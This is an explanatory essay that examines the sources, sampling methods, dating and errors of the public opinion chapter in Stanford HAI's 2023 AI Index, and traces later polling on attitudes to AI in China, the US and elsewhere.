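# The Public Opinion Chapter of Stanford's 2023 AI Index

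## What the chapter is and where its data came from

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual report that collects data on artificial intelligence from many sources and presents it in charts with short commentary. It covers subjects from research papers and investment to legislation and education, and is written for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. A steering committee of academics and industry figures oversees the report, whose co-directors in 2023 were Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International.

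Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), the sixth edition of the AI Index, came out in April 2023. The last of its eight chapters is Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2023), which is about 25 pages long. The editors added it because AI might transform society, and because people who decide how to develop, regulate and use AI need to know what the public thinks. Clark and Perrault wrote in their introduction to the report that "the public is forming sharper opinions about AI".

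HAI called the 2023 chapter new. It was the first that HAI devoted to public opinion under that name, but at least the second about the public. AI Index (2018) had a section headed "Public Interest", on the sentiment of media coverage. Stanford HAI's *Public Perception* (2019), a full chapter, counted how often central banks, legislatures and listed companies mentioned AI, and also covered Google searches and news articles. In its closest measure of popular worries, a tally of press coverage, 17.7% of articles on AI also mentioned jobs, 2.4% mentioned bias and 0.99% mentioned killer robots. The tally measures what journalists write about, and the 2019 chapter contains no survey of opinion.

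The editors put five findings at the front:

- People in China were among the most positive about AI products and services and Americans among the least (78% against 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks).
- Men were more positive than women in both worldwide polls.
- Self-driving cars had few friends. Worldwide, 27% said they would feel safe in one, and 26% of Americans thought driverless passenger vehicles a good idea for society.
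- Americans who felt excited about AI most often hoped for a better life and society, while those who felt concerned most often named lost jobs.
- Among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language models, 77% thought private firms had too much influence, 41% wanted regulation of the field, and 73% thought AI could soon bring revolutionary change to society.

The comparison of China with America also made HAI's list of ten takeaways for the entire report, which helps explain why it travelled furthest.

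The editors also warned of a "paucity of longitudinal survey data", meaning that few surveys ask the same groups of people the same questions about AI over long periods. A single poll result of 35% can't show whether Americans were becoming more or less favorable to AI. Clark and Perrault claimed a change when they used the word "sharper", but the chapter has no earlier results for any survey question to compare with.

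### The five sources

HAI took all the chapter's survey data from other groups. Two of the polls were worldwide. *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022) reports the one that Ipsos, a market-research company, ran for the World Economic Forum. The polling company Gallup ran the other, the *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Pew Research Center (2022), an American research organisation, surveyed only US adults. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers in the NLP Community Metasurvey. NetBase Quid, a company that analyses social media, sorted posts about AI models by tone.

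Of the chapter's data sources, only NetBase Quid is among the organisations that HAI thanks for providing data, and two of its staff are listed as contributors to the chapter. The editors worked from published reports for the polls.

| Source | Fieldwork | Respondents | Route to them | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, for the World Economic Forum | 19 November to 3 December 2021 | 19,504 adults under 75 in 28 countries | Online panel | Agreement with eight statements on AI products and services; areas of life that AI will change or improve |
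| Lloyd's Register Foundation, with Gallup | 2021 | 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories | Interviews by local staff; the 2019 wave used random samples, face to face and by telephone | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years? Would you feel safe in a driverless car? |
| Pew Research Center | 1 to 7 November 2021 | 10,260 US adults | Panel recruited by random sampling, answering online | Excitement and concern about AI in daily life, reasons for each, views of particular uses |
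| Julian Michael and colleagues | May to June 2022 | 480 NLP researchers, 68% with at least two recent papers at the field's main association | Wide distribution in the field | Agreement with statements on the state of the field, ethics and artificial general intelligence |
| NetBase Quid | January to December 2022 | No respondents; 2.74 million social media posts | Automated collection | None; software scored the tone of posts about each AI model and its share of attention |

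The total sample sizes can mislead. The World Risk Poll is by far the largest survey, but it averaged roughly 1,040 people in each of 121 countries and territories, about as many as Ipsos had in its bigger countries. In the United States, Pew surveyed about ten times as many people as Ipsos.

The pollsters also asked different questions. Ipsos asked about AI in "products and services", Gallup about its effect on a whole country over 20 years, and Pew about its role in daily life. Someone who likes their phone's voice assistant but fears for the national job market could truthfully give Ipsos an optimistic answer and Gallup a pessimistic one.

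### Probability samples, online panels and country averages

A probability sample is drawn at random, and everyone in the population has a known chance of being selected. If 100 names are drawn by lot from a town of 1,000 adults, each adult has a one-in-ten chance of selection, so each person drawn represents ten. If 60 of the 100 say yes, the best estimate is that 600 adults in the town would. The likely error can be calculated because the draw is random, and here it is nine or ten percentage points either way.

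Pew's survey is of this kind. *Methodology* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) describes how Pew draws households at random from the US Postal Service's list of addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday to join its panel. Before 2018, it drew telephone numbers instead. Panel members answer online, and Pew gives a tablet and a connection to anyone without internet at home. The stated margin of error is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. In practice, the sampling is messier than the lottery in the example. Of the 11,492 panel members Pew invited to this survey, 89% answered, but the cumulative response rate is 3% once everyone who declined or dropped out earlier is counted. Pew then weights the answers to match known features of the population, which corrects the imbalances it can measure.

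The World Risk Poll probably belongs in the same class. A catalogue record for the 2019 wave, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll, 2019* (2021), lists random samples and interviews done face to face and by telephone. The 2021 wave clearly included people who are offline, since only 63% of people in the countries covered in both waves had used the internet in the past month.

An opt-in online panel, by contrast, is a pool of internet users who have signed up to answer surveys. A pollster that needs 500 adults, half of them women, invites members until 250 women and 250 men have replied. People who never joined cannot be selected, however carefully the pollster fills the quotas. Pew's respondents also answered on screens, and Ipsos manages Pew's panel, but the two surveys differ in how people got into the pool.

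This matters more in some countries than in others. Ipsos regards its samples in 16 countries as representative of adults under 75. It describes its samples in the other 12, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa, as more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and says the results should be read as the views of the more "connected" part of the population. That part can be small. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 31% of people in Southern Asia had been online in the past month. Ipsos weights its results by census figures, but weighting cannot add the opinions of people the panel never reached.

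The third term, country average, is the mean of the countries' percentages, with each country counted equally regardless of population. If 80% agree with a statement in a country of 10 million people and 20% agree in a country of 1 million, the country average is 50%, even though about 75% of the 11 million people agree. Ipsos reports country averages, so India counts as much as Hungary.

The best-known figure is the 52% who said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. It is the simple average of the 28 national results in Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which says that the average "is not intended to suggest a total result". The AI Index nevertheless presented it as a share of the whole sample and called it "a very slight majority". The average doesn't represent the world's population, and it differs slightly from the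 share of respondents who agreed. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries and about 500 in each of the other 17. Pooling the responses gives almost exactly 50%, so the slight majority comes from giving every country equal weight.

### Fieldwork dates and chart labels

All three polls of the public date from 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a common topic of conversation, on 30 November 2022. By then the last Ipsos interviews were almost a year old, and Michael and colleagues had closed their survey of researchers five months earlier. Only the social media data extend past the release, and they cover just ChatGPT's first 32 days.

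Readers could easily miss when the surveys were conducted because the chapter dates them inconsistently. The charts of Ipsos and Pew results are dated 2022, the year of publication. The World Risk Poll's charts are dated 2021, the year of fieldwork, although Lloyd's Register Foundation also published its results in 2022. The editors correctly place the Ipsos survey in late 2021 in the running text, but they call it "a 2022 IPSOS survey" in the highlights and use that version in the top ten takeaways.

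The report's introduction and announcement also made the polling seem to describe 2022. Clark and Perrault opened the introduction with ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stanford HAI's announcement, *2023 AI Index* (2023), has "Newfound Public Scrutiny" in its title and includes the contrast between Chinese and American opinion in a round-up of 2022 trends. Polls from 2021 could not have measured any scrutiny that was new in 2022.

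It is harder to know what respondents had in mind. Ipsos told them that AI means computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence. In its report, Lloyd's Register Foundation gave readers the examples of virtual assistants on phones, medical diagnosis, learning games and climate models, but not chatbots that write essays. The polls are best read as a record of opinion just before such chatbots reached a mass public, which makes them a valuable baseline for later surveys.

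The next edition's chapter, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2024), corrects only one of the two survey dates. Its chart of Pew's results gives the correct year, 2021, but the Ipsos survey is still labeled 2022. The chapter compares that survey with a new Ipsos survey from May and June 2023 and describes the difference as a change "over the last year", although the two surveys were about 18 months apart.

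### The missing methods notes

Footnotes beside the Ipsos and Pew results refer readers to the appendix for the survey methods. The appendix has a short paragraph on each of the three polls, but each paragraph omits the methodology "for brevity" and refers readers to the original report. For the survey of researchers, the appendix gives the number and publishing record of the respondents, then refers readers to the paper. It describes only NetBase Quid's analysis in any detail.

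Compilations normally leave out technical detail, and this one links to its sources. But the chapter never mentions that 12 Ipsos samples lean towards city dwellers and the better-off, or that Ipsos urged caution about its average. These omissions matter more than usual because both facts change how one reads the charts. Both would have fitted into a footnote, and Ipsos printed them under its own charts.

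HAI again left out Ipsos's methods in 2024 and 2025. But beside the results of a 47-country survey of workers, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) includes a short caveat that online surveys can over-represent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies.

Of the five sources, only the Ipsos survey has stayed in the opinion chapter every time. For 2024, the editors kept Pew and the social media analysis, added a University of Toronto survey that covered ChatGPT, and dropped the World Risk Poll and the survey of NLP researchers. In *Public Opinion*, Capstick (2025) replaced Pew and the social media analysis with surveys of American drivers and local officials. Pew returned in 2026, alongside new surveys that compared AI experts' forecasts with the public's.

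## Two worldwide polls that rank countries differently

The chapter's two worldwide polls have opposing results. Ipsos found people in emerging economies more positive about AI than people in rich countries, while Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll found people in low-income regions the most wary of it. The AI Index presents both results a few pages apart without comparing them, and the chapter's highlights include only the Ipsos ranking of countries.

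### The Ipsos ranking

Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 78% agreed, followed by 76% in Saudi Arabia and 71% in India. Only 35% agreed in the United States, and France came last with 31%. Respondents in China were also more likely than those in the US to say AI products made their lives easier (87% versus 41%) and less likely to say the products made them nervous (30% versus 52%).

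Small differences in rank mean little. Ipsos puts the precision of its polls at 3.5 percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents and 5 points for 500. The results can't show whether China or Saudi Arabia was first, or whether Americans were more positive than the French. The 43-point gap between China and the US is much too large to be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the most positive countries also have the least representative samples. Of the 12 countries where agreement was highest, only South Korea has a sample that Ipsos regards as representative. The other 11 samples lean towards urban, educated or affluent people. The 13 countries below the 52% average all have representative samples. On average across countries, 59% of highly educated people agreed with the statement, compared with 45% of the least educated. Some of the divide between emerging and rich countries may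 therefore come from who was on the panels, and the same bias affects the 52% average.

### The World Risk Poll ranking

Gallup's interviewers first told people that there are now "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", then asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The AI Index quotes the question without its opening sentence, although robots that make their own decisions are more unsettling to picture than an AI product.

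Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that 39% of respondents worldwide said "mostly help" and 28% said "mostly harm". Another 22% had no opinion, 8% didn't know or refused to answer, and 2% said neither. In Eastern Asia, 57% said help and 13% said harm, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. At the other extreme, 22% in Eastern Africa said help and 51% said harm, a ratio of 0.4 to 1.

People in several regions that seemed enthusiastic about AI in the Ipsos survey appear more doubtful in this poll. In Southern Asia, which includes India, 31% said AI would help and 36% said it would harm. In Latin America, the figures were 30% and 34%. The editors charted only the ratios, which don't show how many people took no side, a group that made up 44% of respondents in Northern Africa.

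According to Lloyd's Register Foundation (2022), Gallup interviewed people by telephone in 69 countries and territories and in person in 52. It interviewed 3,500 people in China by mobile phone and 3,000 in India face to face. Analysts weighted each national sample to match census figures, then weighted each country by its population aged 15 and over. Unlike the Ipsos average, the 39% is therefore an estimate of the share of people in that age group across the surveyed countries.

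The poll selected people at random, but in some regions few of them took part. The median response rate was 4% in Northern and Western Europe, 5.5% in Eastern Asia and 6% in Northern America, compared with 67% in Eastern Africa. If people who like technology are more willing to answer pollsters, the results for rich countries could be too positive, and weighting by age, sex and education would only partly correct that.

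Weighting by population also gives China great influence over the world figure. Lloyd's Register Foundation published one breakdown that excludes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because Gallup could not ask about discrimination there. In the remaining countries, 35% of people who had experienced discrimination said AI would help and 35% said it would harm. Among those who had not, the figures were 33% and 32%. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have small populations, so most of the worldwide lead for "help" must come from China.

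### Six countries in both polls

The table compares six countries. The second column shows agreement with the Ipsos statement, and the columns to its right come from the World Risk Poll. The last column shows the percentage who chose help among people who chose either help or harm. In China, 56% chose help and 13% chose harm, so the figure is 56 out of 69, or 81%.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks | AI will mostly help | AI will mostly harm | "Help" among those who took a side |
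|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 56% | 13% | 81% |
| South Korea | 62% | 70% | 15% | 82% |
| Japan | 42% | 62% | 13% | 83% |
| Sweden | 40% | 58% | 14% | 81% |
| Germany | 37% | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| United States | 35% | 32% | 34% | 48% |

The gap between China and the US appears in both polls, and it appeared earlier in the World Risk Poll's 2019 wave. The Oxford Internet Institute's analysis of that wave, *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020), reports that 9% of people in China saw AI as risky, while 47% of North Americans were worried about it.

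Only the Ipsos survey shows a gap between China and rich countries in general, with China 36 points ahead of Japan and 41 ahead of Germany. In the World Risk Poll, Japan and Sweden are level with China, and Germany is slightly behind. When Lloyd's Register Foundation ranked countries by the lead of "help" over "harm", China came fifth, behind South Korea, Japan, Finland and Sweden. On this evidence, the editors' contrast between China and America mostly reflects how unusual American opinion is.

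Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that religion is part of the reason. In the US, 58% of people said religion was important in their daily lives, compared with 31% in Northern and Western Europe and 17% in Eastern Asia. Only 25% of religious Americans expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of other Americans. Worldwide, the difference between religious and less religious people remains among those with internet access and post-secondary education. But religion can't fully explain the US result, because even less religious Americans were much less likely to expect AI to mostly help than Swedes or Germans overall.

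### Why the results differ

Sampling explains some of the disagreement between the polls, much more in India than in China. In the World Risk Poll, 44% of people with internet access said AI would mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. Lloyd's Register Foundation found a difference between the two groups at every level of education.

A rough calculation shows how much it could matter that Ipsos reached nobody offline. About 73% of people in Eastern Asia had used the internet in the past month. If that share holds for China and the Ipsos panel represents everyone online there, then between 57% of all adults (if nobody offline agrees with the statement) and 84% (if everyone offline does) would agree. Even the lower figure is far above Japan's 42%. In Southern Asia only 31% had been online. The same calculation for India gives a range of 22% to 91%, so the 71% is nearly useless as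 a national figure.

The wording of the questions is a better explanation than sampling for why Japan, Sweden and Germany look lukewarm about AI in one poll and keen in the other. A German can doubt the value of AI products and still expect AI to be good for the country. Sampling doesn't explain the difference, since Ipsos regards its samples in all three countries as representative.

Answers to another question that Ipsos asked the same people give this some support. It asked whether AI would make particular parts of life better or worse for them and their families. On employment, 48% in China, 45% in Sweden and 43% in Germany said better. China led Sweden by 3 points here, compared with 38 points on the general statement about products. Even with this wording, the polls still differ on Japan and South Korea. Only 22% in Japan and 19% in South Korea expected AI to improve employment, though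 both countries were among the most hopeful in the World Risk Poll.

The form of the Ipsos questions may affect the answers as much as their subject does, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, and this habit is stronger in some countries than in others. India had the third-highest agreement that AI products do more good than harm, but also the highest share of people who said the products made them nervous, at 53%. Japan had the lowest share of nervous people, at 20%, and was at or near the bottom for claiming to understand AI. Japanese respondents seem to have agreed with few statements of any kind. Subtracting the nervous share from the share who saw more benefits puts Japan ahead of India, 22 points to 18. This crude correction suggests that the low share of Japanese who saw more benefits, 42%, reflects reluctance to agree more than dislike of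 AI. The habit explains less about China, which still scores 48 after the subtraction, or about the US, which scores minus 17.

Ipsos published only the share who agreed, so its 35% for the US doesn't mean that 65% saw more drawbacks than benefits. Some of the rest may have been unsure. The World Risk Poll let people say they had no opinion, and 28% in both China and Sweden had none or didn't know. When these people are included, China still ranks below South Korea, Japan, Sweden and Germany, with 56% of all its respondents saying "help".

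People in China may not have told the pollsters what they really thought. In 2021, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup could not ask people in mainland China whether they felt safer than five years earlier, because the question was "deemed too sensitive". It had asked the same question in 2019, when 66% said they felt safer. Since even such a harmless question can become political, questions about AI, which the government promotes, could too.

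Other evidence makes it less likely that fear produced the result. Chinese respondents to the Ipsos survey were willing to express little enthusiasm about jobs. In the World Risk Poll they could avoid the question, and they did so about as often as Swedes. Even if all of the 28% without a view were counted as critics, "help" would still lead in China by 58% to 42%. That calculation doesn't account for people who said "help" without meaning it. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so their view of any single one stays private. Without such a test for AI, the size of the gap between China and the US remains uncertain, though insincere answers would have to be very widespread to eliminate it.

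### Men, women and age groups

Men were more positive than women in both polls, by similar margins. Ipsos found that 55% of men and 49% of women saw more benefits than drawbacks. The widest gap was in claimed knowledge, with 69% of men and 60% of women saying they had a good understanding of AI. In the World Risk Poll, 42% of men and 35% of women said AI would mostly help.

The editors summarised this correctly, but a reader could easily miss that women were only slightly more likely than men to expect harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that 29% of women and 27% of men said "mostly harm". Most of the 7-point difference in optimism arises because more women had no opinion or didn't know (33%, against 28% of men). Unequal internet access explains little of the difference worldwide. Women were 7 points less likely to have been online, and people without access were 16 points less likely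 to say "help", which together would produce a gap of only about one point.

The chapter misprints the share of people under 35 who saw more benefits than drawbacks as 47%, where Ipsos has 57%. Stanford HAI therefore wrote that this group was less likely than people aged 35 to 49 to see more benefits, and offered this as an example of how opinions vary with age. In the Ipsos data, agreement fell with age, from 57% among people under 35 to 53% among those aged 35 to 49 and 46% among those aged 50 to 74. The misprint was detectable from the chapter alone, because age-group figures of 47%, 53% and 46% could produce the overall figure of 52% only if almost all respondents were between 35 and 49.

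### Earlier and later results

The editors overlooked that Gallup, which ran one of the polls they cite, had also asked the help-or-harm question in 2019. World opinion barely changed over the next two years, before ChatGPT was released. Across the countries in both waves, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that "mostly help" went from 40% to 39% and "mostly harm" from 30% to 28%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Because of the pandemic, Gallup switched from personal visits to telephone calls in 36 of the 119 countries and territories surveyed in both waves, which could hide a small change or create one. Opinion can also shift within regions while the world totals stay stable. The Oxford Internet Institute put worry at 47% in North America in 2019, while 34% there said "mostly harm" in 2021. If the two figures are comparable, Americans and Canadians had become noticeably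 less worried.

Lloyd's Register Foundation ran the poll again in 2023 and 2025, but it is unclear whether either wave repeated the AI question. The foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists the risks of AI among the subjects that previous waves had added, and the research priorities it names for the 2025 questionnaire concern climate change, weather and disaster warnings. Even if the question was repeated, China's results would be hard to compare with those from 2021, because Gallup used an opt-in web panel there in both later waves and any change could come from the new sample.

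Ipsos has repeated its question about benefits and drawbacks, and China was in the 2021, 2024 and 2025 waves. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025) puts optimism at 83% in China and 39% in the US in spring 2024. Both figures had risen by 4 or 5 points since 2021, so the gap was practically unchanged at 44 points. Optimism had grown more in some of the other doubtful countries, by 10 points in Germany and France and 8 in Canada and Britain. In India it had fallen from 71% to 62%.

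Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that China's figure for 2025 was 9 points higher than in the first survey, which would put it at about 87%. HAI notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for that year and may not have published them, so outsiders may be unable to check the figure. The same passage lists China among "several European countries" where optimism had grown.

The average across countries has also risen, from 52% in the first survey to 54% in 2023, 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Part of this rise may come from changes in the list of countries. By 2024 Ipsos had dropped Saudi Arabia and Russia and added six others, including Indonesia and Thailand, where 80% and 77% were positive. Optimism also rose in 18 of the 26 countries that Capstick could compare between the first survey and 2024, which is stronger evidence of change.

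Nervousness increased more, but nearly all of the increase came between late 2021 and mid-2023, when the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% to 52%. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. The share then fell to 50% in 2024 and returned to 52% in 2025. Stanford HAI describes nervousness as growing, which is true from 2024 to 2025, but the 2025 figure is the same as the 2023 one. Hope and worry both rose after 2021, so how people in a country answer the question about benefits is a poor guide to how calm they are about AI.

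## The Pew survey of Americans and the analysis of social media posts

The chapter's other two sources measured public opinion in very different ways. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Pew asked a probability sample of Americans a fixed list of questions. NetBase Quid collected 2.74 million social media posts from 2022 and used software to score their tone. It did not sample the people who wrote the posts, so the scores cover only people who chose to post.

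### Excitement, concern and particular uses

From 2020, Pew tried to widen its randomly recruited panel by sending a paper questionnaire and five dollars to households that had ignored the online invitation. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports that of the 27,199 people who had joined the panel since 2014, only 11,492 were still active. People who stay on a panel for years may be unusually public-spirited, so it helps that Pew weights its results for volunteering and voter registration as well as for age and education.

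Pew told respondents that AI computer programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. It then asked whether the increased use of these programs in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. The largest group, 45%, felt equally excited and concerned, while 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited.

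The 18% might have been higher if Pew had not offered a middle answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent probability-sample surveys. In Pew's latest, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll where nearly nine in ten people took a side, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm than good. Negative views were more common than positive ones in all five surveys, but the share of people with a positive view depended a lot on the choices offered.

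Feelings in 2021 also varied with the task. Most people (57%) were excited about AI that could do household chores, and 46% about AI that could do repetitive work. Only 9% were excited about AI making important life decisions for people, while 74% were concerned.

Forty percent of Americans were excited about the use of AI for medical diagnosis, and 35% were concerned. The AI Index listed it among the uses that Americans were most excited about and gave the 35% figure only in the chart. Women were much more likely than men to be concerned (43% against 27%).

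Answers to Pew's later questions about medicine seem to conflict. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2023, updated March 2026) reports that in August 2024, 44% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care and 19% a negative one. But *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Opinion may have become more negative between the two surveys, but the results are also compatible, since people can expect AI to improve medicine and still not want it to diagnose them.

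Pew asked a random half of the sample, 5,153 people, whether three uses of AI were good or bad ideas for society:

- Police use of facial recognition: 46% good, 27% bad, 27% not sure.
- Social media companies using programs to find false information: 38% good, 31% bad, 30% not sure.
- Driverless passenger vehicles: 26% good, 44% bad, 29% not sure.

The editors reported that two uses had more supporters than opponents. They left out a similar result from the other half of the sample, where 33% favored and 24% opposed robotic exoskeletons with built-in AI for manual workers.

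Support for the first two uses came with heavy reservations, which the chapter also omits. Two-thirds of respondents expected police to use this technology to watch Black and Hispanic areas far more than other areas, and 57% thought it would make no difference to crime. Seven in ten thought social media companies' programs were causing censorship of political views.

### Whose views AI designers consider

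Pew also asked how well the people who design AI take account of different groups' experiences and views. About half of Americans said designers did this at least somewhat well for men (51%) and White adults (48%). The figures were 36% for women, 33% for Asian adults, and about a quarter for Black and Hispanic adults. For each group, around four in ten respondents said they were not sure.

Rainie and colleagues report that answers differed by respondents' race, with 47% of Black adults thinking designers did a poor job of considering Black people's views, compared with 29% of White adults. When Pew Research Center asked again in 2024, the share who thought designers considered a group's views well had fallen for all four racial and ethnic groups, to 40% for White adults and 17% for Hispanic adults.

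### The reasons behind the feelings

The chapter's Pew figures on the main reasons for concern and excitement about AI are easy to misread. Pew asked only people who were more concerned than excited for their main reason for concern, and only people who were more excited than concerned for their main reason for excitement. The 45% who felt both equally were asked neither question.

Among the concerned, 19% cited lost jobs, the most common reason. The concerned made up 37% of adults, so that is about 7% of all adults (0.19 × 0.37). The 8% of the concerned who feared that AI would become too powerful or outsmart people are about 3% of all adults. Among the excited, 31% hoped for a better life and society, which is under 6% of all adults. Stanford HAI correctly reported these percentages as shares of each group in the chapter's highlights, but labeled both charts "% of Total" and wrote in the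 text that 31% "of the respondents" believed AI makes life better.

Even the corrected shares are a poor measure of how many people held each worry. Respondents wrote their reasons in their own words, so Pew counted only what came to mind first, and a fifth of the concerned group wrote nothing. Only 2% of that group mentioned a lack of oversight and regulation, from which the editors concluded that Americans were "less concerned" about it. Yet in the same survey, 87% wanted driverless cars to meet higher testing standards than ordinary cars, and 53% worried more that government would regulate social media companies' programs too little than too much.

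Later surveys that asked directly about specific worries found far higher levels of concern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. According to Roser, 73% of respondents to a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Five years of AI progress explain some of the gap between 3% and 73%, but a direct question would have produced a much higher number in 2021 too.

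### Two questions about driverless cars

In its highlight on self-driving cars, Stanford HAI put Pew's 26% beside the World Risk Poll's finding that 27% of people worldwide said they would feel safe in a car without a human driver. In that poll, 65% said they would not, and 8% didn't know or refused to answer. In the heading, Stanford HAI claimed that people across the world "and especially America" remain unconvinced.

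The two polls asked about different things. People's confidence as passengers can differ from their views on whether driverless cars would be good for society. For example, a confident passenger may worry about taxi drivers' jobs. Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 29% did. The near-identical percentages are a coincidence. Even if the questions had matched, a one-point difference wouldn't justify singling out America.

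Pew did ask a question closer to the World Risk Poll's. Rainie and colleagues found that 37% of Americans would definitely or probably want to ride in a driverless car and 63% would not. 39% thought that widespread use of driverless cars would reduce road deaths and injuries, and 27% thought it would increase them. Americans were wary of these cars, but these results don't show that they were warier than people in the rest of the world.

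### Concern since 2021

Pew has repeated its question about excitement and concern five times. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full series:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
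| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in Americans' concern about AI happened in about seven months. Pew's second survey began on 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and found concern almost unchanged from a year earlier. By the following August, it had risen by 14 points. Ipsos found a similar rise in nervousness across many countries between late 2021 and mid-2023, and Pew's December survey suggests that, in the United States at least, the rise came in the first half of 2023. The AI Index was published in April 2023, during this rise, and reported the 2021 figures.

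After the first survey, Pew dropped the definition from its question and replaced "artificial intelligence computer programs" with "artificial intelligence (AI)". The change probably made little difference, because the December 2022 result under the new wording was close to the earlier result.

National concern has been flat since 2023, but it has risen among the young and fallen among people in late middle age. According to Pew Research Center, concern among adults under 30 was 31% in 2021, 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, while it barely changed among people aged 30 to 49 or 65 and over. Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in concern. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Roser gives Pew's 2026 figures as 49% and 56%, so most of the rise since the chapter's survey has been among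 Democrats.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans are as concerned about AI as they were in July 2023, although 44% of adults now use ChatGPT, compared with 18% who had ever used it then. Asked which kind of AI first comes to mind, 29% of respondents named chatbots, the most common answer, and fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars. Pew's series therefore tracks feelings about a technology that has changed, from programs that recognize speech and pictures to ones that hold a conversation.

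### How software turns posts into a score

NetBase Quid searches for posts that contain chosen words, then uses software to judge the tone of each post. *#GoingtotheFair*, a study of online talk about agricultural fairs that used the same company's software, explains that the software assesses the sentiment towards every subject in a sentence. In "ChatGPT writes better emails than my boss", for example, the software should find positive sentiment towards ChatGPT and negative sentiment towards the boss.

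*Public Perceptions of Veterinarians from Social and Online Media Listening*, another study based on NetBase, defines the net sentiment score as the percentage of positive posts minus the percentage of negative ones, excluding neutral posts. If 66% of these posts about ChatGPT are positive and 34% are negative, the score is 66 − 34 = +32, which was ChatGPT's score for the last quarter of 2022.

NetBase's score leaves out neutral posts, so adding 900 of them to those 100 would leave it at +32, even though only one post in ten would then express any feeling. Other analysts divide by all posts, which would give about +3. In *The Online Dissemination of Nature–Health Concepts*, 61% of tweets were positive, 16% negative and 23% neutral, which gives a score of 45 by that study's formula and about 58 by NetBase's. Stanford HAI doesn't mention neutral posts, so readers can't tell what share of the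 posts about any model expressed a feeling.

A post's tone is also a poor guide to what its writer thinks of AI. In one post that the editors quote, Sam Altman calls ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and warns against relying on it for anything important. Software would probably score the post as negative, even though Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### Checking the commentary against the charts

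The table gives eight of the chapter's 15 models. A dash marks a quarter for which the charts have no figure.

| Model | Purpose | Net sentiment by quarter, 2022 | Share of AI conversation by quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | Writing software | 60, 79, 71, 70 | 2%, <1%, <1%, 1% |
| LaMDA | Conversation | 73, −9, −11, 44 | 1%, 35%, 9%, <1% |
| Stable Diffusion | Making images | –, –, 35, 52 | –, –, 19%, 19% |
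| Make-A-Video | Making videos | –, –, 4, 9 | –, –, 33%, 15% |
| Whisper | Transcribing speech | –, –, 85, 69 | –, –, <1%, <1% |
| AlphaTensor | Finding faster algorithms | –, –, –, 96 | –, –, –, 1% |
| GLM-130B | Generating text | –, –, –, 55 | –, –, –, <1% |
| ChatGPT | Conversation | –, –, –, 32 | –, –, –, 52% |

Some of the chapter's commentary fits its charts. LaMDA, a Google system, went from 1% of the social media conversation to 35% in the second quarter, when a Google employee said it was sentient. Its sentiment scores for that quarter and the next are the only negative ones among the 36 in the chart. AlphaCode scored between 60 and 79 all year, which supports the editors' description of sentiment toward it as consistently high.

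AlphaCode did not have the highest average, although the editors say it did. Its four quarterly scores average 70, while Whisper's two average 77 and AlphaTensor's only score was 96. Weighting the quarters by number of posts would not put AlphaCode first, since it never scored above 79. It does have the highest average of the four models with scores for all four quarters, which may be what the editors meant.

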